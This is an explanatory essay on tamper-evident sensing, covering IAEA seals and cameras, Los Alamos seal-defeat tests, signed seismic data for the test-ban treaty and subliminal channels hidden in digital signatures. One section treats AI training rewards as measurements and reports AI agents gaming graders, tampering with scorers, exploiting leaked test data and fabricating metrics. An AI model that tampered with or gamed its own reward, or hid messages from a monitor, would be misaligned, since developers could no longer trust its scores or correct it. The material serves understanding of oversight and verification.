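# Tamper-evident and authenticated sensing: protecting a measurement from a party that wants it to be wrong

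## How a measurement can be falsified and what protection means

Tamper-evident and authenticated sensing is the engineering of measurements that stay trustworthy when someone near the equipment would benefit from a wrong reading. Most of its methods come from nuclear inspection and arms control, where one party measures what another might prefer to hide. Related devices are used in lorries, cash machines and computer processors. AI training poses a similar problem. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour. The score is a measurement, and a system can sometimes raise it by interfering with the scoring.

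An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, may install a radiation detector in a store for spent nuclear fuel, test it and leave. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) says that such a device must work without a fault while the inspector is away, for example for three months, and that the inspector must be able to recognise falsified data. During that time, the people nearest to the detector are the plant's staff, whose declarations it is there to check. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) explains that specialists reviewing new equipment for weaknesses treat the plant operator, supported by the host nation, as the adversary. According to Myre and Eaton's *A Systems Approach to Tamper Protection*, such an adversary has considerable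 time, knowledge of the instrument's design and nearly unlimited resources. Treating the operator as an adversary also benefits an honest one, because an unexplained error in data that nobody can authenticate may bring a lawful plant under suspicion of diverting nuclear material.

Inspectors could stay in the plant instead, but every visit takes staff away from their work to escort them, and some operations last too long to watch. Refuelling a light-water reactor can take weeks, and the IAEA leaves cameras and radiation detectors to record it. War can also keep inspectors out. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that unattended monitoring played a vital part in tracking nuclear material where inspectors had limited access, particularly in Ukraine. It also puts the availability of the agency's surveillance, measurement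 and electronic sealing systems above 99.9 per cent. That figure is one minus the share of uses in which a system failed, so it measures breakdowns and would miss successful falsification, which leaves the system appearing to work.

### The measuring channel

Suppose the agency wants to know whether anyone has removed fuel from the store. Some of the fuel's radiation passes through whatever lies between the fuel and the detector, and the detector turns the radiation that reaches it into electrical pulses. A cable carries the pulses to a cabinet, where electronics count and digitise them and a computer stores the counts with their times. The cable can be long. *Active Time-Domain Reflectometry for Unattended Safeguards Systems* (2016), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, reports that components are often 100 metres or more apart. The agency gets the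 record over a data link or through an inspector's visit, and an analyst uses software to compare it with the operator's declaration. Someone then decides whether to accept the declaration, ask a question or send a team.

Everything between the fuel and that decision is the measuring channel. The analyst reasons backwards along it, from the record to the pulses, then to the radiation, and finally to the fuel. A party that wants a false conclusion needs to invalidate only one of those steps.

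### Five places to interfere

An operator who can reach the record can change the data after the detector has produced them by editing a stored file, replacing March's counts with February's, or cutting into the cable and feeding in pulses from a generator. *Front-End Electronics for Verification Measurements* (Smith, 2014) gives cable intrusion and sensor replacement as examples of high-priority scenarios from work on the IAEA's unattended systems.

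Replacing the sensor is an attack on the device, which includes the sensor, its electronics, its software and any secret keys inside. An attacker can reach the device before it is installed, so Tolk and colleagues want enclosures that also show any opening during shipping and storage. They do not normally accept a locked cabinet as a substitute. An attacker can also ruin a component with heat or excessive voltage, and Myre and Eaton warn that this kind of sabotage can be mistaken for poor reliability. Their example, a surveillance camera, therefore has temperature labels, humidity labels and radiation detectors inside its housing.

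An operator can also change the sensor's surroundings without touching the device or its data. A sheet of lead in front of the detector lowers the count. A photograph of a quiet room, placed in front of the camera, produces months of footage with no activity. Myre and Eaton say an ideal system should detect both the shielding and the substituted scene. Their example system could distinguish a lost video signal from a cloth over the camera, but they describe no defence against the photograph.

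A measurement also depends on its readers, the people and programs that interpret the record, and on how they respond. Myre and Eaton note that tamper switches may be prone to false alarms, and inspectors may come to discount a switch that often trips for innocent reasons. When the evidence is ambiguous, an inspector can report only that the question of tampering is open, which may be enough for an operator with something to hide. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, so deceiving the reader there may mean deceiving a program. For the response, Tolk and colleagues require a plan, written in advance, for re-establishing trust in a system after a possible breach.

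The last place is the quantity itself, where the interested party doesn't need to tamper with anything. A state can make weapons material in an undeclared building while every detector in the declared store is intact and every reading is true. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an inspection system focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Unlike the sheet of lead, a secret building leaves the reading of the fuel in the store correct. Better seals on the detector would not help, because the agency most needed to know about material that was somewhere else.

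### Three kinds of protection

*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, by Weingart, a specialist in secure hardware at IBM, sorts physical protection by what happens when someone attacks, and compares each kind to something familiar. Tamper-resistant protection makes interference slow, difficult or expensive, like the steel of a bank vault. Tamper-responsive protection detects interference as it happens and responds at once, like a burglar alarm. In a computing device, it usually responds by erasing secret keys. Tamper-evident protection leaves a sign that a later inspection can find, like the ring on a bottle cap that breaks at the first opening. Engineers in nuclear safeguards often call this "tamper-indicating".

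A seal is a tamper-evident device. NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* says that a seal must record access permanently and unambiguously, but need not prevent it. Weingart observes that evidence of tampering goes unfound if nobody looks for it, so even a perfect seal is useful only if someone inspects it.

Designers often combine several features so that each protects another. Myre and Eaton describe an enclosure with a surface that can't be restored once broken and a switch that detects the surface's removal. An intruder can't disable the switch without breaking the surface, or remove the surface intact without first disabling the switch.

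### Host and monitor

In arms control, the party under inspection may have legitimate secrets. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes the usual arrangement, in which a host makes a declaration about its nuclear material or weapons and a monitor relies on a measurement taken on the host's premises to verify it. The monitor needs authentication, the assurance that equipment and data are genuine and unaltered. The host needs certification, the assurance that the equipment will not reveal secrets about the item or the building around it.

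On paper, the host wants total confidence in certification, while the monitor accepts "appropriate" confidence in authentication, but either side can veto the design. The two demands also conflict in practice, because each party wants to be the last to handle the instrument so that the other can't alter it afterward.

*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) distinguishes between authenticating equipment and authenticating data. The monitor uses inspection and seals to check that the hardware and software report accurately. It uses cryptography to check that the data came from the specified equipment, that the equipment took them in the agreed period, and that nobody altered them afterwards.

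### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing a single character of the file gives an entirely different hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. A monitor who holds the correct hash can therefore check a large record by computing one short string. The hash alone does not stop forgery, because a forger who replaces the file can also compute a new hash and substitute it for the old one.

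An authentication code closes that gap with a secret key shared by the sensor and the monitor. The sensor computes a short code from the data and the key and attaches it to the data. The monitor repeats the computation and compares the results. Skogmo (1989), in *TRACE*, describes a version for a television camera with a 10-bit code. Ten bits allow 1,024 values, so a forger who guessed would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Modern codes are far longer. The method's weakness is that anyone who can check a code can also produce one, so if the monitor gives the host the key to check the data, the host can forge readings.

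A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device signs each reading, in practice by signing a hash of the data, with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the host can verify readings without being able to forge them. The monitor can also show a signed reading to a third party as evidence of who produced it. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the United States government standard by Chen, Moody and colleagues, describes this use. Signing does not hide the data, so keeping readings secret also requires encryption.

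All of this protects data only once the device has signed them. Skogmo's scheme works only if the camera, the authenticator and the link between them are safe from tampering. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant designed with long cables between the sensors and the digitising electronics. When someone noticed that the raw signals could be replaced with false ones, the plant had to fit several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit, with sealed junction boxes, into a finished building. They advise signing the data as close to the sensor as possible. Signed data can travel through unprotected cables, and in at least one installation they cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers. For existing systems with long cables carrying unsigned signals, Smith and colleagues at three American laboratories have looked for signs of intrusion in the cable's behaviour, for instance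 by sending a pulse down it and examining the echo, which a splice would disturb.

A signature shows who sent a reading and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reading is true. If the operator slides a sheet of lead in front of the detector, the device will sign the low count, and the signature will be valid. A valid signature also does not show that a reading is recent, so a host could resubmit last month's genuine record. Tolk therefore includes the time of measurement among the things to authenticate.

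### Reward as a measurement

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure makes behaviour that received higher rewards more likely. The grader is the program, model or person that assigns the reward. For example, a program may run tests on code, and a model trained on human ratings may score an essay. What developers care about, such as a correct proof or an honest answer, seldom comes as a number, so they reward a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the system receives.

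The channel from behaviour to reward can be tampered with in the same five places. The record is the stored score or results file, which a system with access could simply write. The device is the grader's code and any feedback that developers use to train the grader. Everitt and colleagues cite a real bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game; a capable system could use such a bug to set its own score. For the sensor's surroundings, they imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its satellite navigation that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In another of their examples, a simulated robot earns reward for the diamonds that its camera shows in a goal area, and it covers the view with fake diamonds, much like putting a photograph in front of a surveillance camera.

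When a person or a trained model judges the work, that grader is the reader of the measurement, and it can be misled without being altered. *HARVE* (2026) lists several ways a legal answer can win an undeserved score, including invented cases, Latin maxims without substance, and reasoning that matches the outcome the user prefers. The developers decide how to respond to the score, and they may continue training even after seeing a suspicious one.

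An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates the effect of measuring the wrong quantity. A language model has to produce a string of twelve digits, each a 1 or a 2, but the grader checks only the last two. An answer with the first ten digits wrong and the last two right earns the same reward as a fully correct one. Since the last two digits have only four possible values, a random guess earns full reward a quarter of the time. The grader works as written and no one has altered it. Everitt and colleagues call such cases gaming and distinguish them from tampering, in which the system influences the reward process.

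The comparison with the plant is inexact because the developer owns the premises and the equipment, while the interested party is the system being trained. That system doesn't need anything like an operator's cunning, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised the number, whether or not the system represents that behavior as cheating.

Everitt and colleagues thought that the systems of their day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) has since classified 500 runs, from one of its settings, in which AI research agents obtained reward illegitimately. In 403 of them the agent exploited leaked test data, so the score no longer measured performance on unseen problems. Agents tampered with the scorer in 24 runs and fabricated the metric in 27. Only about a tenth of the sample therefore involved interference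 with the device or the record, though the proportions would presumably change with the tasks and with what the agents could access.

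## Seals on nuclear containers

A seal can save an inspector from recounting the fuel in a container and remeasuring its radiation at every visit, because the earlier results still hold if nobody has opened the container. Safeguards staff use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or changed the verified material since the last check. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), seals and cameras let the agency remeasure material less often, but they back up measurement rather than replace it. Inspectors also start with the seals when they return after a long absence. In June 2026 the agency was hoping to return to Iran, where its first goal would be to check whether its seals on previously inspected material were intact, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*.

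### How a seal works

The IAEA has used one type, a small copper and brass seal, since the 1960s. An inspector runs a loop of wire through the container's fastening and snaps a copper cap onto the base that holds the wire. The cap can't be reused, so anyone who opens the container has to cut the wire or damage the seal.

A seal must do more than show damage when opened, because an intruder could throw the damaged seal away and fit a new one. Each seal therefore has unique markings across the inner surfaces of its cap and base, which the agency records before issuing the seal. At the end of the seal's service, someone compares the markings with the record and looks for signs of opening.

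A seal need not keep anyone out. An intruder who cuts it off has not defeated it, because the next inspector will find it broken or missing. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) defines defeating a seal as removing it and then resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Roger Johnston worked in a team that specialised in breaking security devices at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

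A seal gives evidence only about the opening it closes. Johnston, in *Research on Improving Cargo Security*, warns that someone can also get into a cargo container through its walls, and that the repair can be surprisingly good. IAEA inspectors therefore examine the enclosure as well as the seal.

### The IAEA's seals

The drawback of the metal cap seal is that it can't be verified on site. The inspector has to cut it off, fit a replacement and carry the old one back to Vienna, where staff check the markings inside. Until they do, nobody knows whether the seal that came off the container was the one the agency put on. Fournier (2016) reported in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* that the agency distributed and verified about 16,000 of these seals a year.

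Inspectors can check a COBRA seal on site. A cable of many optical fibres has both ends inside the seal's body. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable makes a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and again at the next visit, then compares the two images. Because the pattern doesn't exist until the seal is closed, nobody can copy it in advance. In 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency was deploying about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually alongside a metal cap seal.

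Metal and fibre seals can show that someone opened a container, but not when. The electronic optical sealing system sends a pulse of light around a fibre loop at short intervals and stores the date, time and duration of every opening in an encrypted memory. The plant's own staff can therefore attach and detach the seal when they need access to the material. Inspectors later compare the recorded openings with the operator's declared activities, and they can also query the seal remotely. The IAEA has begun to replace this system with a newer electronic model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had deployed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

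The metal cap seal also has a successor, the field verifiable passive seal. The IAEA describes it as a device no larger than a coin, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with no battery or electronics, that an inspector can fit without tools. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces, which the inspector checks on the spot with a handheld reader and reference photographs. The reader's software records who fitted and checked the seal, where, and when, information that staff used to manage by hand. The agency planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and eventually retire the older copper and brass seal. The replacement was still under way in mid-2025.

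Checking the seal on site gives a faster answer, but it requires the agency to protect the reader as well as the seal. Staff in Vienna examine a metal cap seal out of the host's reach, while the new seal's result depends on a reader that the inspector carries into the plant. Johnston lists tampering with readers among the main classes of attack on seals.

The agency does not use a separate seal on some containers. Instead, a laser scanner maps the surface of the weld that closes a storage cask, and a later scan shows whether it is still the same weld. Inspectors used this method on spent-fuel casks in Canada in 2024. A related system, the laser curtain, detects anyone or anything entering a defined area, so the agency does not have to seal every cask inside it. Five facilities in four states had a laser curtain by the end of 2024.

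Cameras cover some of what seals miss. They take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. The interval can be long in a store where moving anything requires a crane, since the crane would still be there for the next picture.

In 2025, the latest year with counts, the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency's annual report for 2024 gives figures of about 25,800 seals and containment systems and 1,359 cameras, with the cameras spread across 231 facilities in 33 states and Taiwan. The agency also shared the use of 411 cameras belonging to state or regional authorities. In 2009 it verified about 28,200 seals, 30 per cent of them without removing them, and had 1,133 cameras. The seal figures count the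 checks made in a year, not the seals in place at any moment. Neither they nor the agency's availability figure can show whether someone has defeated a seal.

### The Los Alamos tests

To find out how well seals resist a determined intruder, someone has to try to defeat them. By 2005 the Los Alamos team had been studying tamper detection for 13 years. Its members included physicists, mechanical technicians, an artist, an industrial psychologist and a former car-body repairman.

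The assessors first learned how people really used a seal. They asked junior staff, because managers and manufacturers often had an incomplete or unrealistic picture. They then handled the seal, proposed attacks without criticising each other's ideas, and chose the most promising to develop. They tried simple methods first, even on sophisticated seals, because simple methods were usually enough. The full procedure ends with rigorous tests of the attacks and countermeasures, but few sponsors were willing to pay for this testing.

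The sample grew over the years from 94 designs to 198, then 213 and 244. The 244 designs ranged from simple mechanical seals to advanced electronic ones, and their prices varied by a factor of 10,000. More than half were in use for critical applications, and about 19 per cent played some part in nuclear safeguards. Johnston reported in 2005 that the team could defeat every seal it had studied.

| Results for 244 seal designs | Median | Mean |
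|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of designs took much more time or money to defeat than the rest. The attack time covers only the minutes or seconds spent at the container. Preparation elsewhere might take much longer, but the time at the container matters most to an intruder who has to avoid a guard or the next camera picture.

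More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. Across 393 attacks, the correlation between price and attack time was 0.10, so price could account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in attack time. In a linear fit, attack time rose by 270 milliseconds per dollar, which means a seal costing ten dollars more would have taken less than three seconds longer to defeat on average. A seal's level of technology predicted attack time only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.19.

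Johnston attributes this to the intruder's freedom to choose where to attack. A manufacturer can spend heavily on making a seal hard to counterfeit, but the intruder may try to defeat it another way. A few expensive designs may have been much better than the rest, but the correlation means that a buyer could not have identified them by price.

The 43-second average pools nuclear seals with those on lorries, medicines and ballot boxes, and the tests came well before the field verifiable seal, so it should not be read as the time needed to get past an IAEA seal. The tests also measured how quickly specialists could carry out an attack, not how often an inspector would miss it. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, acknowledge that sponsors rarely paid for blind trials, in which inspectors examine seals without knowing which ones the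 team has attacked. Most settled for a description or a demonstration.

Other limits made the team's task harder than a real intruder's. Sponsors sometimes supplied only one sample and wanted it back undamaged, whereas an intruder could practise on many because most manufacturers give samples away. The team also could not tell when it had found the best attack.

### Four grades of defeat

Whether an attack succeeds depends on how closely someone looks afterwards. The team therefore graded each defeat by the most thorough inspection that it would survive:

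- A type 1 defeat fools an inspector who follows the usual procedure.
- A type 2 defeat fools an inspector who examines the outside of the seal with unusual care.
- A type 3 defeat fools an inspector who also opens the seal and examines the inside.
- A type 4 defeat fools an examiner with the best forensic techniques available.

The team gave the highest grade to about 15 per cent, or roughly 43, of the 289 defeats it had demonstrated on 198 designs. Johnston and Garcia used this grade when they could not identify any technology that would reveal the attack. They concede that it partly reflects ignorance, since nobody can prove that no such technology exists.

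The remaining 85 per cent of the defeats are more encouraging. In each case, the seal still held evidence of the attack, and some available inspection would have found it, even if only a forensic one.

Closer inspection can also produce more false alarms. Seals get scratched, dirty and worn in ordinary use, and an inspector has to decide how much wear is suspicious. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more seals that nobody has tampered with. Johnston and Garcia consider missed attacks and false alarms about equally undesirable in most applications, since a mistaken accusation can have serious consequences. If IAEA inspectors wrongly suspected one seal in a hundred, 24,000 checks a year would produce some 240 false alarms, each casting suspicion on a government. False alarms matter less where the goods are cheap enough to throw away on suspicion, or where a laboratory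 can settle doubtful cases.

Tests of seals make attacks look easier to detect than they would be on an ordinary working day. Inspectors who know they are in an experiment become unusually suspicious, and security managers tend to send their best people.

### Why procedure matters more than hardware

Johnston uses the term "use protocol" for everything people do with a seal, officially or unofficially. It covers buying, shipping, storage, fitting, inspection, record keeping, removal and disposal, as well as training and how the organisation responds to signs of tampering.

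The team identified at least 105 types of attack, most of which fall into ten classes. Three classes target the workings of a seal in service: opening it without damage, hiding damage after it has been opened, and interfering with its electronics. The others exploit the arrangements around the seal. An attacker may introduce a defect before the seal reaches the container, get a duplicate from inside the factory, or make one outside it. An attacker may also target the register of serial numbers, the reader, or the sealing process, since a seal fitted wrongly gives no protection. The last class is waiting for the staff to make a mistake. A stronger cable or a tougher casing would do little against most of these attacks.

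Johnston notes that a counterfeit seal usually has to match only the superficial appearance and apparent performance of the original, so how good it must be depends on the inspection. A crude copy may get past someone who glances at a serial number, but a copy would have to be far better to pass the IAEA's comparison of markings inside the cap.

Staff may also skip the procedure entirely. Security people call it "gundecking" when an inspector reports checking a seal without having done so. Johnston and Garcia describe organisations so focused on satisfying auditors that they lose sight of actual security. They also report that managers alarmed by a demonstration often ask whether there is a simple fix. There usually is one, but the managers are reassured to hear this and never implement it.

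The two authors conclude that a seal is no better than its use protocol, and the test results largely support them. A seal's price barely predicted how long an attack took, and better inspection could in principle have caught most of the defeats. No known inspection would reveal the other 15 per cent, so for those the monitor needs a different seal or a second source of evidence.

### Are seals worth using?

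Johnston has often heard people conclude from figures like these that seals are useless, which he regards as a double standard, since few people expect a lock or a safe to be invulnerable and nobody gives up locks because burglars can open them. In the team's experience, simple, inexpensive countermeasures almost always exist and can greatly improve a seal's ability to detect tampering. They may involve changing the seal or how people use it. Inspectors need to understand the particular seal's weaknesses, look for the most likely attacks, and have seen examples of attacked seals.

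The reply is plausible, particularly because closer inspection would have caught many of the defeats, but it depends largely on the team's experience. The sponsors who declined to pay for rigorous tests of the attacks generally declined to pay for tests of the countermeasures too. Johnston and Garcia warn that a countermeasure can introduce new weaknesses. They recommend a new assessment after every change, but organisations rarely carry one out.

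Another defence of seals is that they seldom work alone. A sealed container may stand in a building with guards, fences and intrusion detectors, and an intruder has to get past all of them. Johnston and Garcia mention these layers mainly as a complication, because their interactions are extraordinarily hard to analyse. If a seal and a camera each miss one intrusion in ten, together they will miss one in a hundred only if their failures are independent. A party that controls the building may be able to make both fail at once.

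Layered security is less effective when the suspect is the party being inspected. Fences and guards keep thieves away from nuclear material, but they belong to the plant's operator or the state. The IAEA can rely only on the layers it controls, chiefly its own seals, cameras and measurements. This is a good reason to put both a COBRA seal and a metal cap seal on a container, since an intruder has to defeat two different mechanisms and two kinds of inspection. If a seal looks suspicious, inspectors can fall back on counting and measuring the material, provided they still have access to it.

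### Seals with no alarm to hide

Johnston traces much of the trouble to the fact that a conventional seal, once opened, has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which may take months. During that time, the person who wants to conceal it has access to the seal and can hide or erase the evidence, or replace the whole seal with a fresh one.

The Los Alamos team's answer was the "anti-evidence" seal, which stores evidence that the container is unopened instead of recording that someone has opened it. The monitor places secret information in the seal at installation, and opening the container destroys it at once. An inspector can then tell whether the container has stayed shut by checking whether the secret is intact. To hide an opening, an intruder would have to restore the destroyed secret rather than conceal an alarm. Tamper-responsive computing devices use the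 same idea when they erase their keys.

One prototype, the Time Trap, contains a code that changes over time and that an outsider cannot predict. When the container opens, the seal displays the code for that moment and erases all future codes. The inspector notes the code and the time, and the monitor checks that they match. If an intruder had opened the container a week earlier, the seal would have displayed the code for that time and could not display the correct one now. The parts cost less than eight dollars, and the seal is reusable.

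The same code also exposes gundecking, the faking of inspection reports. An inspector can learn the right value only by opening the container, so a report without that value shows that the inspection did not take place. The seal can sit inside the container, with nothing on the outside for an intruder to study. By 2006 the team had developed more than 20 kinds of anti-evidence seal.

These seals still depend on keeping a secret. Anyone who obtained the code sequence from the monitor's office, or read it out of the device before the erasure, could build a convincing counterfeit. An accidental erasure would look exactly like an intrusion, so a seal with unreliable parts would raise false alarms. Johnston gives no attack times for the anti-evidence designs. His own team invented them, and he and Garcia caution elsewhere against relying on developers to assess their own products. He claims only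 that the designs are better than conventional seals, and he expects that it will always be possible to defeat any seal.

Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, has kept the conventional approach but tried to make the evidence impossible to remove. It has developed materials that show permanent "bruising" when someone damages them. An enclosure made of one of these materials could reveal an attempt to get in through a wall as well as through the lid, and an inspector could see the mark without having to judge whether a faint scratch was innocent. An intruder who can't repair the bruise could still try to replace the whole enclosure with an unmarked copy, so the enclosure needs a unique identity, just as the copper cap does.

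## Signed seismic data for the nuclear test ban

Sandia also worked on the link from a sensor to a monitor in another country, which no enclosure can cover. The problem arose in plans to verify a ban on nuclear tests. A seismometer inside the country under suspicion records a small underground explosion more clearly than one far away, but the host country could try to alter its data. The host would also want to know what else the monitor's electronics were transmitting from its territory.

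Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, described the laboratory's solution in a series of papers. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) assumes that both parties are deceitful. The host must be able to read everything the station sends, and the monitor must be able to detect any forgery. The data must also convince third parties, because an accusation of secret testing is of little use if other governments have only the accuser's word for it.

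### From encryption to chained channels

Encryption alone protects the monitor well against forged messages. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros. The station encrypts all 64 bits together so that a change to any part of the result scrambles the whole message on decryption. The monitor accepts a message only if the 16 zeros reappear. A host without the key can only guess, and a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being accepted.

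The host, however, sees only encrypted data and can't tell whether it describes ground motion or something else. The monitor can't give the host the key in advance, because the host could use it to encrypt false data. Simmons describes a compromise in which the monitor changes the key for every message and gives the host the old key as soon as the message has been sent. The host can then check what left the country, but too late to stop it, and a long message could contain many secrets.

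With an authentication code, the data stay readable, so the host can inspect them before they leave. But the monitor shares the station's secret key, so it could forge a record of an explosion. The host could therefore dismiss a genuine record as a forgery, and an outsider couldn't tell which party was right.

Digital signatures solve only part of this problem, because someone has to put the private key into the station. Whichever party supplied the equipment, the monitor or the host, may have kept a copy of the key.

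Simmons proposed chaining two or more authentication channels, each belonging to a different party. In the simplest case, the host and the monitor each contribute an authenticator with its own secret key, and a record counts as genuine only if it passes both checks. Neither can forge a record without the other's key, and each has to trust only the part it supplied. A third government that fears collusion between them can add its own channel, since a forgery requires the cooperation of every party. A party also can't discredit old records by publishing its own key, because the other channels still authenticate them.

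### Messages hidden in signatures

A host that can read the data may still miss information hidden in it. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of this problem to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Simmons found that such a signature could carry a second message that the host could not detect, and he called this a subliminal channel.

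His 1985 paper explains the idea with a single hidden bit. The monitor tells the host that its device has one secret encryption key, but the device has two, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The host's decryption key recovers the same readable message from the output of either, so the host finds the data it expected and lets the message through. The monitor also decrypts the message, then encrypts it again with each secret key to see which one the device used, and so learns the bit.

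Ten such bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify one silo in a field of 1,000. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, explains that this alarmed the host because a sensor meant to report only whether a silo held a missile could also reveal the silo's location, which an enemy could use in a first strike. According to the paper, one early design for treaty equipment had this weakness.

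Practical signature schemes leave more room. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer has a secret key *x* and chooses a fresh random number *k* for each message *M*. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, computed from a public prime *p* and a public base *g*:

*r* = *g*^*k* (mod *p*)

*s* = (*M* − *xr*) / *k* (mod *p* − 1)

Many values of *k* give a valid signature on the same message, so the device can hide a secret in its choice of *k*. One way is to try values of *k* until the last ten bits of *r* match a ten-bit secret, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. Each further bit doubles the average number of attempts, so this method suits only short secrets. Alternatively, the device can share *x* with the monitor and use the hidden message itself as *k*. The monitor then solves the second equation for *k*. This channel can carry as much as the open message does, but a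 monitor that knows *x* can also forge signatures, which brings back the problem that signatures were meant to solve.

The host can't find a hidden message by examining the signature, because a well-disguised *k* looks as random as one that carries no message. To rule one out, the host would have to control how the device chooses *k*, and the monitor may not want to give the host that much access to its signing equipment.

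People disagreed about whether the American government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a relative of ElGamal's scheme, made subliminal communication easier. Simmons (1994), in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, presented it as a convenient carrier for hidden messages, and some people suspected that its designers had intended this. Anderson and colleagues argued the opposite. They found a further channel in ElGamal's scheme that exposes only part of the secret key, and showed that the DSA's mathematical structure closes it, though the two simpler methods still work with the DSA.

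### From recommendation to working network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996, according to CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022). CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, is building the International Monitoring System to detect violations. The planned network has 321 stations, 170 of them seismic. The others record sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, or collect radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO (2025) counted 301 stations installed by 30 June 2025, with 292 certified as meeting its specifications.

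Subliminal channels are less of a threat here than in a missile field. The treaty lists the stations, and member states are to receive the data, so a station's location is not secret. A dishonest signing device could still leak its private key a few bits at a time, and whoever collected the bits could eventually forge the station's data.

Authentication is harder when many parties need to check the data. By April 2011, 182 states had signed the treaty. If they all used a shared key to check a station's data, any of them could forge the data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, therefore recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many parties, applied at all critical stations. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) extended the recommendation to commands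 sent to the stations and called for tamper protection around the sensors.

Draelos also noted that the participants had yet to agree on a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. Engineers were therefore choosing protections before governments had agreed on which attacks to guard against. Sandia later built demonstrations. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* describes one that added authentication hardware to an existing station, another that built it into a new system, and a third that tested key management.

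A signature is convincing only if whoever checks it has the right public key. Someone who could get the data centre to accept a false key for a station could sign anything in that station's name. The usual safeguard is a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular station, but everyone then has to trust the issuer. Draelos advised dividing that trust among several parties.

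*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes an unnamed international organisation's environmental monitoring network, whose member states might not trust each other. Several people had to request the same certificate before the system would issue it. The designers had considered splitting the signing key mathematically, but the available methods had flaws and did not work with the DSA. Many members insisted on the DSA because its keys could in principle only sign. They feared that RSA, the main alternative, would put encryption technology into undesirable hands, since its keys can also encrypt. As in Simmons's chain, no one person can produce a false result, but the protection comes from office procedure rather than separate keys.

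### How the stations sign their data today

*CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter written mostly by staff of the test ban treaty organisation (CTBTO), explains how the monitoring system authenticates its data. Each station keeps its private key in a tamper-resistant device that reports attempts to interfere with it. The primary seismic stations and the stations that record sound in the oceans and the air send data continuously in frames. For the main type of seismic data, a frame covers no more than ten seconds. In the newer of the two data formats, the station signs the data from each sensor channel separately and then signs the whole frame. Each frame also has a sequence number, so the data centre in Vienna can tell if one is missing. CTBTO runs the certificate system, and stations check the signature on a command before carrying it out.

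The 120 auxiliary seismic stations send data only when the centre asks for them, after the primary network has detected an event. This would give an operator some time to prepare a false record, so it is important that the station signs its data when it records them. The auxiliary stations' message format allows signatures but also has versions without them.

According to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), the hardware device generates the key pair internally, so nobody has to deliver a private key to the station. The centre does not use data with a failed signature to detect events. That rule keeps forgeries out, but an operator who could spoil the signatures could remove a station from the analysis without forging anything.

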